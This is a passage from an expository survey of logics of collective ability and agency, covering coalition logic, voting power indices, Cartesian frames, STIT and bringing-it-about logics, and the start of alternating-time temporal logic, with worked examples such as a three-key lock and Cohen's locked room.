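If C cannot ensure φ, then for each of C's joint actions the others have a response that leads to not-φ, so they are β-effective for not-φ. But they may not be α-effective for it, because that requires a single joint action that leads to not-φ whatever C does. In matching pennies, as we saw, the others have no such action.

When a coalition can't force an outcome, whether the remaining players can prevent it depends on the game. In the two-of-three lock they always can, because a coalition that can't force the lock open has at most one member, and the remaining keyholders can keep it shut. Pauly calls games with this property *determined*. In a determined game, "they could not have ensured it" implies "the others could have prevented it". The matching-dial lock is not determined, so the implication fails there.

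The implication holds in every game for two coalitions, the one containing all agents and the empty one. If all agents together can't ensure φ, then φ is impossible and not-φ will come about whatever they do. If the empty coalition can't ensure φ, then φ is not inevitable, so all agents together can ensure not-φ.

Wang works out which other inferences about inability are valid. If a large coalition can't do something, no part of it can. The reverse doesn't hold, since Ada and Ben can open the lock together but neither can alone. A group that can't ensure an easier goal also can't ensure a harder one that includes it. If a club's organisers can't ensure that at least half the members come to a meeting, they can't ensure that all of them come. But being unable to ensure that all come doesn't mean they can't ensure that half do.

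Full control and full inability are two of the four cases in the classification from *Beyond Ability*. The other two are one-sided:

| | C can ensure not-φ | C cannot ensure not-φ |
|---|---|---|
| **C can ensure φ** | full control | positive determination |
| **C cannot ensure φ** | adverse determination | full inability |

When all four movers are needed to lift the piano, each has *adverse determination* over "the piano goes up" and *positive determination* over "the piano stays down". These two labels therefore swap when we negate the proposition, while the other two stay the same.

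Regularity implies that if one coalition has full control over a proposition, everyone outside it has full inability. The converse is false, because Dora and Emil both have full inability over "open" but neither has control.

Wang also proves that if a coalition has no control over two propositions, one of which implies the other, then it has no control over any proposition between them in strength, so those need not be checked separately. Suppose a member of parliament can neither ensure nor prevent that the budget passes unamended, and can neither ensure nor prevent that it passes in some form. Then the same is true of "the budget passes with at most three amendments". This follows from monotonicity, because if the member could ensure that the budget passes with at most three amendments, they could ensure that it passes in some form, and if they could prevent it from passing with at most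 three, they could prevent it from passing unamended.

An agent with full inability may still have a good deal of influence, so the name can mislead. Ada has full inability over her lock, as does a passer-by who has no key, and Dora has it over hers. But Ada's key decides the result whenever exactly one of the other two keyholders turns theirs, and Dora could decide the result at her lock if she saw Emil's dial first. The passer-by never makes a difference. Comparing people's influence requires something like the power indices of voting theory, which measure how often a voter's choice changes the result.

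### Chairs, dice and broken vases

Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that Pauly's models make three overly strong assumptions, which they call seriality, independence of agents and determinism.

*Seriality* means that every coalition always has a joint action available. This is false once somebody has won a game of rock-paper-scissors. Li and Ju grant that one can avoid the problem by giving the players a single action, "do nothing", once the game is over. Pauly's dissertation instead allows states where play has ended and weakens the safety axiom so that it need not apply there.

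*Independence of agents* means that if separate coalitions each have a joint action available, they can also perform those actions together. In one of Li and Ju's examples, two people are in a room with one chair. Either can sit on it, but not both. In another example, from Marek Sergot, two people can each walk through a narrow doorway, but not at the same time.

One could reply that the actions are attempts, since two people can always both try to sit down. Li and Ju have two objections to this. If all actions are attempts, every combination of them is available, and we can no longer say in the ordinary sense that the two people cannot sit at the same time. And if both do try, it is natural to think that their actions do not determine who gets the chair.

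That introduces the assumption of *determinism*, that a complete combination of actions has exactly one outcome. If two people each throw a die and the higher number wins, their actions leave the result open. Tilting a table with a vase on it also leaves the result open, because the vase may or may not fall. The standard remedy is to add chance or the environment as another player. Li and Ju think this sometimes makes sense, but they repeat Sergot's objection that if two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to suppose that nature did something to contribute.

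Determinism also affects the problem about "or". Clem can hit the upper or lower half of the dartboard without being able to hit either half on request. Pauly's models cannot represent this if Clem is the only agent, because each of her actions then has a single result, so an action that ensures "upper or lower" must ensure one of the two. Pauly notes that formulas describing this kind of ability can be true only when there is a second agent, which in Clem's case could be the wind.

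Li and Ju's logic makes none of the three assumptions, and they prove that it is complete. They construct it by finding an equivalent set of axioms for Pauly's logic in which each assumption has its own axiom, then removing those three axioms. The remaining axioms are that no coalition can ensure a contradiction, that a coalition keeps its powers when it gains members, and that a coalition that can ensure φ can also ensure anything that is true in every possible outcome where φ is true.

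Giving up determinism changes fairly little. "Possible" and "all agents together can ensure it" are no longer equivalent, which is right when chance plays a part. Giving up independence has a larger effect because it changes what a guarantee is. In Li and Ju's models, an action is available if it is compatible with at least one thing the others might do, and we then consider only the outcomes compatible with it. In the room with one chair, the first person can therefore "ensure" sitting on it, and the second, by taking the chair, can "ensure" that the first does not. Both statements are true at once, so regularity fails. "Whatever the others do" now means "whatever the others do, provided that it leaves my action possible".

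Suppose we describe the same room in terms of attempts and leave open what happens if both people try to get the chair. Then neither person can guarantee getting it. This is the right answer if we want to know what each can rely on without the other's cooperation, but to get it we have to give up determinism while keeping independence.

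## How do the powers of members add up to the power of the group?

Suppose the harbour staff can ensure that the sea gate is shut by dusk, and the road crew can ensure that the land gate is. If the groups have no members in common, they can together ensure that both gates are shut. This principle is called superadditivity, and it is one of the axioms of coalition logic. Applied to real groups, it means that one group's use of its power cannot stop another from using its own. The principle still holds if the road crew needs a tractor that the harbour staff may be using. In that case the road crew cannot ensure that its gate is shut, because a group can ensure an outcome only if it can bring it about *whatever the others do*.

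For coalitions C and D with no common member, the proof takes three steps:

1. C has a joint action *a* that leads to φ whatever the agents outside C do, and D has a joint action *b* that leads to ψ whatever the agents outside D do.
2. Since C and D share no members, *a* and *b* together give each member of C ∪ D exactly one action, so they form a joint action of C ∪ D.
3. If the members perform it, φ holds because everyone else, including D, is outside C, and ψ holds because everyone else, including C, is outside D. So φ ∧ ψ holds whatever the remaining agents do.

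If the coalitions overlap, the second step fails. Ada and Ben can force the two-of-three lock open, and Ben and Cleo can force it to stay shut, but Ben can't both turn his key and leave it alone. This can happen even when the two goals don't contradict each other. In a clinic with two surgeons and one anaesthetist, either surgeon can operate at noon with the anaesthetist's help, but the three of them can't perform both operations at noon.

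Superadditivity sets only a minimum for what a group can do. Ada and Ben can each guarantee alone only that the lock will be open or shut, so combining their separate guarantees adds nothing, but they can force the lock open by acting together.

We also can't work out this extra power from what the members can do alone. Suppose another three-key lock opens if an odd number of people turn their keys. As with the two-of-three lock, no individual can force either outcome. But no pair can force one here either, because the third person can always change the result. The powers of pairs therefore differ between the two locks, even though the powers of individuals are the same.

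### Ten people and one key

In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, by contrast, each member seems able to do something that the group cannot. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with a single key. Whoever takes the key to the door can leave, but the door lets only one person out before closing for good. Nobody tries to get the key. According to Cohen, each of the ten is free to leave, but they are collectively unfree to leave.

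"Each can leave" means that for each person, there is a possible outcome in which that person leaves. "All can leave together" means that there is a possible outcome in which everybody leaves. The first does not imply the second. For example, each of ten runners may be able to win a race, but they can't all win it.

However, "each can leave" means only that each prisoner would get out if they tried and nobody else did. If two prisoners could each guarantee their own exit, then by superadditivity they could together guarantee that both got out, which the door makes impossible. So at most one of the ten has such a guarantee, perhaps the person nearest the key. All ten together can guarantee the exit of any one person they choose, but not of two. Cohen's room is therefore consistent with superadditivity.

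Cohen thought that the working class is unfree if its members cannot all leave it, even if any one of them could. He was arguing against the view that workers under capitalism are free because any of them could rise out of the class. He accepted that each could, and in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985), a reply to George Brenkert, he defends this on the ground that there are more routes out than workers trying to take them.

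John Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom*, objected that telephone subscribers can't all use the network at the same time either, and we don't usually think this makes them unfree. Cohen's distinction still holds, since the subscribers can't all call at once. But the example shows that being unable to do something all together need not be a kind of unfreedom, so Cohen needs a further reason why the room is worse than the telephone network.

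Andreas Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, offers such a reason but denies that it involves a separate freedom of the group. (Schmidt is not the Schmid who wrote about the subway case.) He argues that a society's freedom is just the combined freedom of its members, partly because everybody belongs to countless groups, including the people who share their surname, and anyone who counts the freedom of groups separately has to say which groups matter. He thinks the room is wrong because the prisoners dominate one another, since any of them could lock the rest in for good by leaving. A telephone subscriber has hardly any such power over the others.

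Matthew Kramer also explains the room in terms of individuals. He argues that each prisoner lacks the freedom to leave without trapping the others, which is more valuable than the freedom to leave by trapping them. Schmidt replies with a variant in which nine of the prisoners are justly convicted and the tenth is innocent. If anyone leaves, the convicts who remain serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner, if still inside, stays for life. The innocent prisoner must wait two hours before being allowed to leave. Their leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer's explanation no longer applies, but during those two hours their freedom depends entirely on what the nine convicts decide.

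As Schmidt notes, Frank Hindriks objects that only groups organised to make decisions can be free or unfree, and the ten prisoners are not such a group. These critics have a strong case against treating the group's inability as a further loss of freedom, but none of them gives a reason to doubt that the group has this inability.

### Ada's share

If it takes two people to open the lock, how much of the power to open it is Ada's? Voting theorists have two standard measures of a voter's power. Both count the cases where a voter is *decisive*, meaning that the outcome would have been different if that voter alone had voted differently.

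The first is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. *Voting in the European Union* points out that Lionel Penrose had already defined and used it in 1946. A voter's index is the fraction of the sets of yes-voters including that voter that would win with the voter and lose without. Four sets of key-turners include Ada: Ada alone, Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo, and all three. She is decisive in the two pairs, so her index is 2/4, or 1/2. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) explains that some authors rescale the index so that everyone's values add up to 1. Each keyholder's rescaled index is 1/3.

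Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the other index in 1954. As *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) describes it, the voters line up and vote yes one after another. The *pivotal* voter is the first whose vote secures the result, whatever the later voters do. A voter's index is the proportion of all orders in which that voter is pivotal. In the two-of-three lock, the second person in line is always pivotal. Ada is second in two of the six orders, so her index is 1/3.

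The difference between 1/2 and 1/3 comes from different assumptions about how people vote. Suppose each keyholder turns their key with probability *p*. Ada is decisive when exactly one of the other two turns a key, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If everyone tosses their own fair coin, this is 1/2. If everyone has the same unknown *p*, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average is

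∫₀¹ 2*p*(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3.

Philip Straffin proved in 1977 that this holds in general. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) reports that the Banzhaf index is a voter's chance of making a difference if voters are independent, and the Shapley–Shubik index is that chance if they are homogeneous, as in the second calculation. People also use the Shapley–Shubik index to estimate what share of a prize a voter can expect if the winners divide it among themselves.

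Voting weight can be a poor guide to either index. The figures below are for voting under the Treaty of Rome, where a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 31.3% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

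Belgium, for example, was decisive if the others had cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. That required support from the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries, with or without Luxembourg, which makes 6 of the 32 possible combinations of the other countries' votes. Luxembourg could never be decisive, because the others would have had to cast 11 votes in favour and each of them had an even number of votes. *Voting power*, a post on a mathematics website, adds that Luxembourg would have gained power if another state with one vote had joined and the threshold had stayed at 12. Two large countries, Belgium and the newcomer would then have had 11 votes, and Luxembourg could have supplied the twelfth.

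The Banzhaf index isolates what a voter adds to luck, which partly answers the obvious objection that these indices measure luck or influence rather than ability. If everybody tosses a coin, even Luxembourg ends up on the winning side half the time by luck alone. Ada gets the outcome she "votes" for in six of the eight combinations, or 3/4 of the time. Under the independence assumption, a voter's chance of success is always 1/2 plus half their Banzhaf index. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) notes that the Shapley–Shubik index has no corresponding formula.

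But I think the objection is right that whether Ada is decisive still depends on what Ben and Cleo do. The same calculation for the matching-dial lock makes Dora decisive 100 per cent of the time, because changing her setting always changes the result, even though she can't guarantee any result. A similar measure for whole groups, James Coleman's "power of a collectivity to act", is the proportion of all combinations of votes that pass a proposal. For the six countries it was 14 out of 64, or about 22 per cent, although together they could pass any proposal they liked.

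Decisiveness may not fully capture influence. If Ada, Ben and Cleo all turn their keys, none of them is decisive, because the other two would still have opened the lock. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) therefore proposes a measure that also gives voters partial credit for such contributions.

### Moving the line between agent and environment

Effectivity functions and voting indices both start from a fixed list of players. But we can also choose what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment. We can treat a sports team as the agent, with its opponents and the playing field as the environment, or treat one player as the agent, with the teammates in the environment too. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed *Cartesian frames* in 2020 to compare such descriptions. They come from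 agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research about what agents are, but they apply to agents of any kind.

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world *a · e* to each pair of options. We can write it as a table like the one for Ada and Ben, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. In Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent can *ensure* a set S of worlds if some row contains only worlds in S, which is the same as α-effectivity. The agent can *prevent* S if some row contains no worlds in S, and it can *control* S if it can both ensure and prevent S, which Wang calls full control.

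Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter* gives an example in which Alice and Bob can each press a button or leave it alone. The worlds differ only in whether the button ends up pressed. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment.

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| presses | pressed | pressed |
| doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

The top row shows that Alice can ensure "pressed". No row consists only of "not pressed", so she can't prevent it and therefore does not control it. Bob's frame is the same. If we treat the two as a team, nothing is left to the environment, so there is a single column. Three of the team's four joint actions lead to "pressed" and one leads to "not pressed". The theory treats duplicate rows as the same option, so we can delete them. This leaves one row for each result, which means the team controls the button although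 neither member does.

In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define two ways for one agent to be a subagent of another. If Alice and Bob form a team, Alice is a *multiplicative* subagent of it, because we get her frame by moving Bob's choices from the agent into the environment. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. In one of their examples, a driver chooses among three roads. The seaside road is worth 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather, the highway is always worth 5, and the country road is always worth 6. The driver can therefore ensure a 6, but a driver who has committed to not taking the country road is an additive subagent and can ensure only a 5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained by combining the two steps. The larger agent first commits to some subset of its options, and then some of its remaining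 choices move into the environment.

Going from members to a team is harder because Alice's and Bob's frames do not show whether a third person, Charlie, might also press the button. If Charlie were present, their individual frames would look the same after we deleted duplicate columns, but the two of them could no longer keep the button unpressed. The operation that combines frames into a team, called the *tensor*, allows for every environment consistent with both frames. Two environments are consistent with Alice's and Bob's frames. In one, the button is pressed only if one of them presses it, and in the other, it is pressed whatever they do. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, modifies the tensor so that it can delete such spurious environments. Shah points out that a more detailed set of worlds, which records who pressed the button, also solves the problem.

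An effectivity function avoids this difficulty because it already contains an entry for the team. But it discards information that a frame keeps. Dora and a passer-by who can't touch the dials have the same entry in the effectivity function, but Dora's frame has two rows with different results and the passer-by's has only one.

Frames can also represent what an agent can observe. The agent can *observe* whether S is true if, for any two of its options, it has another that works like the first when S is true and like the second when S is false. Suppose the worlds record both dial settings, and Dora sees Emil's dial before choosing. She then has four options: left, right, copy Emil, and do the opposite. The last two give her control of the lock, but she can't control Emil's setting. Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no agent can both observe and control the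 same thing.

The definition of control is demanding. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent sees the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteor might have struck before the agent was born. The meteor column leaves the agent with no control over anything, because the agent's choice of row makes no difference there. The theory's *assuming* operation removes columns, so we can still say what the agent controls if there is no meteor. But as with Ben's morning habit, removing the columns where other people refuse to help would count their power as the agent's.

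Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the theory as an account of what an agent could do, rather than what it does or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability for later work and only begin to include utility. Frames also have no built-in notion of time, although an option can be a whole plan and a world a whole history. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) gives each agent its own dimension in the table and adds a weaker, probabilistic kind of ensuring.

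Using a frame also means assuming that its agent can choose any row, so Dora and Emil have the same frame as a team whether or not they can talk to each other.

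## When has a group actually brought something about?

Suppose that one evening Ada and Ben turn their keys, Cleo waits, and the lock opens. We can't tell who opened it from what each group can guarantee, because any two of the three could have forced the lock open, and that is just as true on evenings when nobody turns a key. To say who opened it, we need a logic of what agents actually do.

The best-known one is the logic of *seeing to it that*, or STIT, which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) explains that STIT starts from the idea that we can rewrite any sentence about an action as a sentence about its result. For example, "Ada and Ben open the lock" becomes "Ada and Ben see to it that the lock is open".

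### Choices as sets of histories

STIT represents time as a branching tree. Each point in the tree is a *moment*, with a single past and a future that branches. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, representing one full way the world could go. Many histories can pass through the same moment and divide later.

An agent's options at a moment sort the histories passing through that moment into *cells*. The agent chooses one cell, which rules out every history outside it. Other agents may still affect which of the remaining histories comes about. No choice can separate two histories that divide only at a later moment.

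In the two-of-three lock example, Ada, Ben and Cleo all choose at the same moment, and we ignore everything after the lock has opened or stayed shut. Eight histories pass through that moment. We name each one after the people who turn their keys in it, so AB is the history where Ada and Ben turn and Cleo waits, and 0 is the history where nobody turns. The lock opens in ABC, AB, AC and BC.

| Person | Cell for turning the key | Cell for waiting |
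|---|---|---|
| Ada | ABC, AB, AC, A | BC, B, C, 0 |
| Ben | ABC, AB, BC, B | AC, A, C, 0 |
| Cleo | ABC, AC, BC, C | AB, A, B, 0 |

A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices. If Ada and Ben both turn their keys, only the histories ABC and AB remain. All three people's choices together leave a single history.

STIT theorists assume that choices are *independent*, meaning that if we pick one cell for each agent, the cells share at least one history. In *In the realm of agents*, Belnap and Perloff (1993) consider an apparent exception with characters from *The Three Musketeers*. Porthos can use some coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there are too few coins for both. They answer, as we did for the road crew and the tractor, that if Porthos can repay the debt whatever Athos chooses, then Athos cannot guarantee the meals. They think a real exception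 would have to resemble quantum entanglement, where distant events are each undetermined but perfectly correlated.

Herzig and colleagues accept independence for choosing or trying but are less sure about it for acting, because of cases like the two people at the narrow doorway. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) still treats the principle as pivotal. It drops the tree, however, because moments divided into cells are enough when the language does not mention time.

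### What was bound to happen anyway

The simplest STIT operator, written [C cstit]φ, is named after the philosopher Brian Chellas. In this sense, a group C sees to it that φ if φ holds in every history that C's actual choice leaves open. In history AB, Ada and Ben see to it that the lock opens, because it opens in both histories that their choice allows, AB and ABC. Ada alone does not, because her choice also allows history A, in which the lock stays shut.

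This operator gives odd results for anything inevitable. If the lock has rusted open, it is open in every history, so Ada, Ben and any passer-by all "see to it" that it is open. They also all see to it that two plus two is four. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, therefore add a condition. C sees to it that φ in the *deliberative* sense, [C dstit]φ, if two things are true:

- φ holds in every history that C's choice leaves open;
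- φ fails in some other history through the same moment.

Nobody sees to it in this sense that a rusted lock is open.

The deliberative operator's extra condition is only that the result could have failed, not that it would have failed without this agent. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) gives an example in which a bomb explodes if either of two people presses a button, and both do. Each of them sees to it that the bomb explodes, since it would not have exploded if both had held back, even though neither could have prevented the explosion alone.

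We can now describe the subway case, with three passengers, when nobody intervenes. By staying put, any two of them see to it that the beating continues. They also *refrain* from stopping it, which in STIT means seeing to it that one does not see to it. A single passenger does not refrain in this sense, because it was settled from the start that she would not stop the beating alone. (Whether anyone deserves blame is a further question.)

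### Being able as possibly doing

◇φ means that φ holds in at least one history through this moment. ◇[C cstit]φ then means that C has a joint choice after which φ holds whatever the others choose, which we have been calling a guarantee. Ada and Ben have such a choice even in history 0, where they open nothing.

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009), in *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, explain why a translation of coalition logic into STIT must also mention time. In coalition logic, ⟨C⟩φ is about the next state, so we can consistently say that a lock is bound to be open at the next step and shut at the one after. If we translate each guarantee as just ◇[C cstit], we end up saying the lock is bound to be both open and shut now.

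They add an operator X, meaning "at the next moment", and translate ⟨C⟩φ as ◇[C cstit]Xφ. They assume that everyone's choices together determine what happens, and that time has no end. A formula is then a theorem of coalition logic if and only if its translation is a theorem of their STIT logic. In 2006 the same three researchers did something similar for alternating-time temporal logic, which extends coalition logic to strategies over many steps.

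In the combined language, we can say that Ada and Ben could have opened the lock but did not. We still can't say that they would have done it *by turning their keys*, because the language has no names for actions. Herzig and Lorini's *A dynamic logic of agency I* instead starts from operators for actions and defines the powers of coalitions from them.

The proof of superadditivity carries over to STIT. Independence ensures that two coalitions with no common member can use their powers in the same history. Together they then see to both results, because a group sees to everything that any part of it sees to. This last principle is harmless when we ask what a group can do, but it causes problems when we ask what the group did.

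### Members who did nothing

In history AB, Ada and Ben see to it that the lock opens. So do Ada, Ben and Cleo, although Cleo never touched her key, and so do Ada, Ben and a passer-by. Adding a member can only reduce the set of histories that a group leaves possible, so the larger group still guarantees any result that the smaller group guaranteed. The deliberative condition doesn't rule out these larger groups, because it only requires that the lock could have stayed shut.

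Belnap and Perloff deal with these idle members by defining a stricter notion. A group *strictly* sees to it that φ if it sees to it that φ and no smaller group within it does. They prove that whenever a group strictly sees to it that φ, it also sees to it that it strictly does so. The stricter notion therefore still describes something the group does, even though the second half of the definition denies that other groups did something.

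The stricter notion has an odd consequence when Ada, Ben and Cleo all turn their keys. Each pair strictly sees to it that the lock opens, but the three together do not, because any one of them could drop out of the group. It would be wrong to conclude that one of them was idle. Sergot therefore counts as *contributors* all the members of all the minimal groups, and as bystanders everyone else. For the lock, this gives:

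| Who turns a key | Result | Minimal groups that see to it | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | open | each of the three pairs | Ada, Ben, Cleo |
| Ada and Ben | open | Ada and Ben | Ada, Ben |
| only Ada | shut | Ben and Cleo | Ben, Cleo |
| nobody | shut | each of the three pairs | Ada, Ben, Cleo |

When only Ada turns her key, she is a bystander to the lock staying shut. This label seems right for a passenger who tries to stop the bully while the other two look on.

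We can also find the contributors by asking who was needed. A group is *necessary* for a result if the choices of everyone outside it would not have secured the result on their own. When all three people turn their keys, no single person is necessary, but every pair is. Sergot proves that the minimal necessary groups, taken together, always contain the same people as the minimal groups that see to the result. The necessity test avoids the problem that decisiveness had with this case.

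Sergot also applies the test to the 2016 Brexit referendum. The whole electorate, including the people who voted Remain, saw to it that Leave won. The contributors are the Leave voters and the abstainers. The abstainers count because they could have voted Remain, so the Leave voters' choices did not secure the result on their own.

Belnap and Perloff think the plain notion is often what speakers mean or should mean. They discuss the claim that a group of ladies-in-waiting took the Queen's diamonds to a ball, which can be true on the plain reading even if one of the ladies carried nothing.

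Requiring every member to be needed does not help when a group's action leads to a result without ensuring it. Suppose somebody throws a vase out of a window, and it breaks although it might have survived. Nobody saw to it that the vase broke, because no choice ensured that it would. For such cases, Sergot holds everyone else's actions fixed and asks whether the group could have ensured that the result did not occur. The thrower could have done so by holding on to the vase.

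Another of Sergot's examples shows that STIT does not represent causes. A man may jump from a high building, and an onlooker screams only if he jumps. If we treat jumping and screaming as simultaneous choices, the onlooker, by screaming, "sees to it" that the man dies, because he dies in every history where she screams. This model breaks the rule of independence, since she cannot scream unless he jumps. If we put the scream at a later moment, his death is already settled when she screams, so she no longer sees to it in the deliberative sense. But this fix only works if we know the causal order before we draw the tree.

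### Getting someone else to do it

Groups often act through other people, but STIT leaves surprisingly little room for this. If Ada sees to it that Ben sees to it that φ, in Chellas's sense, then φ was settled whatever they chose. With the deliberative operator, she can never see to it that he sees to anything. Both results follow from independence, which means that Ada's choice leaves all of Ben's options open.

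Belnap and Perloff accept that we say such things all the time and look for other ways to express them. When the Queen orders d'Artagnan to fetch her diamonds, she sees to it that he is *obliged* to fetch them. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell, and Bonacieux chooses which. In other cases, one person makes it very probable that another will act.

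### How much of this can we compute?

STIT without time is decidable for individuals, meaning that a computer can always determine whether a formula is true in at least one model. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, show that this problem is NP-complete for one agent and much harder, NEXPTIME-complete, for several.

Groups make it harder still. Broersen and colleagues report two theorems that Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008. With at least three agents, group STIT is undecidable, and no finite set of axiom schemas generates all its valid formulas. (*Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) gives the threshold for undecidability as more than three agents, but the proof relies on a related logic that is already undecidable with three.)

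These results are about reasoning over all possible models, but for a particular lock with eight histories, we can determine directly who sees to what. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* also shows that if we limit how many actions each agent has, we can translate group STIT into a better-behaved logic.

The main obstacle is the assumption that a group's choice is exactly the overlap of its members' choices. Broersen and colleagues also study a decidable logic without this assumption, where a larger group's choice only has to be at least as specific as the choice of any part of it. In one of their models, with three agents and two possible outcomes, no agent alone can choose between the outcomes, but every pair can. If a pair's choice were just the overlap of its members' choices, no pair could do this, because neither member's choice rules out either outcome. They suggest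 that in complex social situations, groups may have actions that we cannot attribute to individuals.

### Bringing it about

A rival tradition studies the phrase "brings it about that" rather than building a group's agency out of its members' choices. Its main figures are Stig and Helle Kanger (who wrote about parliamentary rights in 1966), Ingmar Pörn (1970s) and Dag Elgesem (1990s). For Elgesem, acting means exercising an ability in pursuit of a goal.

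Elgesem's models, as Herzig and colleagues present them, assign a set of worlds to each combination of agent, world and goal. These are the worlds where the agent exercises the ability they have in the original world to achieve that goal. The agent is able to achieve the goal if the set has any members, and brings it about if the original world is one of them. As in deliberative STIT, no agent can bring about something that is true regardless.

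*Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* (Troquard, 2014) extends this account to groups. On Chellas's reading of STIT, someone who sees to it that a letter is sent also sees to it that the letter is sent or burnt. This inference does not hold for bringing about, because agency is directed at the goal and not at its logical consequences.

Ability is also different from a guarantee. A lion in a zoo is able to catch zebras, though it never gets the opportunity. Ann can have the ability to turn a light on while Bill has the ability to turn it off, a combination that coalition logic rules out. A single success can be enough for ability. Bob Beamon jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics, and Elgesem would not deny that he had the ability to do it that day, whether or not he could have repeated it.

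Writers in this tradition also disagreed about idle members. The Kangers assumed that if a party brings something about, so does every larger parliamentary group containing it. Lars Lindahl objected that a group brings something about only if every member contributes, so the Kangers' principle would make anyone count as a contributor.

Troquard, like Lindahl, rejects superadditivity for what groups do. Jimmy Page and Robert Plant wrote "Immigrant Song", and they wrote "Black Dog" with John Paul Jones, but it does not follow that the three of them wrote both songs. Troquard keeps a weaker principle, that if two groups bring about two results at the same time, their members are together *able* to bring about both. Here the groups may overlap, because their shared members have just shown that the two tasks do not conflict.

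The drawback is that, apart from such links with ability, a coalition in this logic is like one more individual, so we cannot infer which group opened the lock from which keyholders turned their keys.

Troquard (2025) argues in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* that when a group brings about an outcome, existing logics also credit either every larger group containing it or none. The paper proposes to explain what a group does by how its members help one another. Ada *successfully assists* Ben in achieving φ if Ben tries to achieve φ and Ada brings it about that φ holds if he tries. A group brings about φ if a suitable network of such assistance connects its members. For example, three people lift a piano together if each of them tries to, and each brings it about that the piano goes up if the other two try. A fourth mover who neither tries nor helps is not part of the group that lifts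 it.

The same analysis can show why a joint effort failed. In the *Peanuts* comic strips, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and pulls it away at the last moment. He tries, but she does not bring it about that he kicks the ball if he tries. Troquard lets whoever applies the logic choose which networks count as suitable, and the strictness of the test depends on that choice.

### Does anyone have to intend the result?

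The names of the two traditions suggest a distinction about intention that their logics do not make. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot 2008) cites Risto Hilpinen's observation that "seeing to it" usually suggests a deliberate action, while we can bring something about by accident. But in STIT a choice is only a cell of histories, and Belnap and Perloff deliberately say as little as possible about intention. If Ada and Ben each turn a key out of habit, without knowing that the other exists, they still see to it that the lock opens.

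Elgesem and Troquard require a goal, but the agents need not be aware of it. Beamon was trying to jump far, but probably did not intend to jump exactly 8.90 metres. In Troquard's example of a group, two scholars start chatting during a conference break and end up walking in the park, keeping pace with each other though they never agreed to go anywhere.

In Sergot's use of "brings it about", an agent doesn't even need a goal. For example, suppose two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. If only one of them lifts, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. An agent can bring about the breakage without knowing about the vase or the other agent. Sergot deliberately leaves out intention and awareness to see how much we can say about collective agency without them.

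These accounts differ on the subway passengers. In STIT, any two of them saw to it that the beating continued, even if they only wanted to get home. On Troquard's account, they brought it about only if its continuing was in some sense their goal.

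## What can a group achieve over time?

Two passengers who want to stop the bully need more than one move. They have to get up, reach him, grab him and hold him until the police arrive, while he tries to get free. The guarantees described so far cover only one round of choices, which is too short for goals like these.

Computer scientists ran into the same limitation with systems meant to run indefinitely. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the example of a processor that needs to read a memory cell. An older logic could express that it is always *possible* for the processor to read the cell eventually, but this might be true only because the other processors could leave the cell free. A designer wants to know whether the processor can get access whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express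 such questions.

### From actions to strategies

In ATL, as in coalition logic, each state has its own game form. Alur and colleagues call a model of this kind a *concurrent game structure* and assume that it has finitely many states. Play moves from state to state without end. A *strategy* specifies an agent's action after every possible sequence of states so far, and a coalition's joint strategy contains one strategy for each member.

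Three operators describe what a coalition can achieve with such a strategy.

| Formula | C has a joint strategy that ensures, whatever the others do, that |
|---|---|
| ⟨C⟩Xφ | φ is true at the next step |
| ⟨C⟩Gφ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| ⟨C⟩φUψ | ψ is true sooner or later, and φ is true until then |

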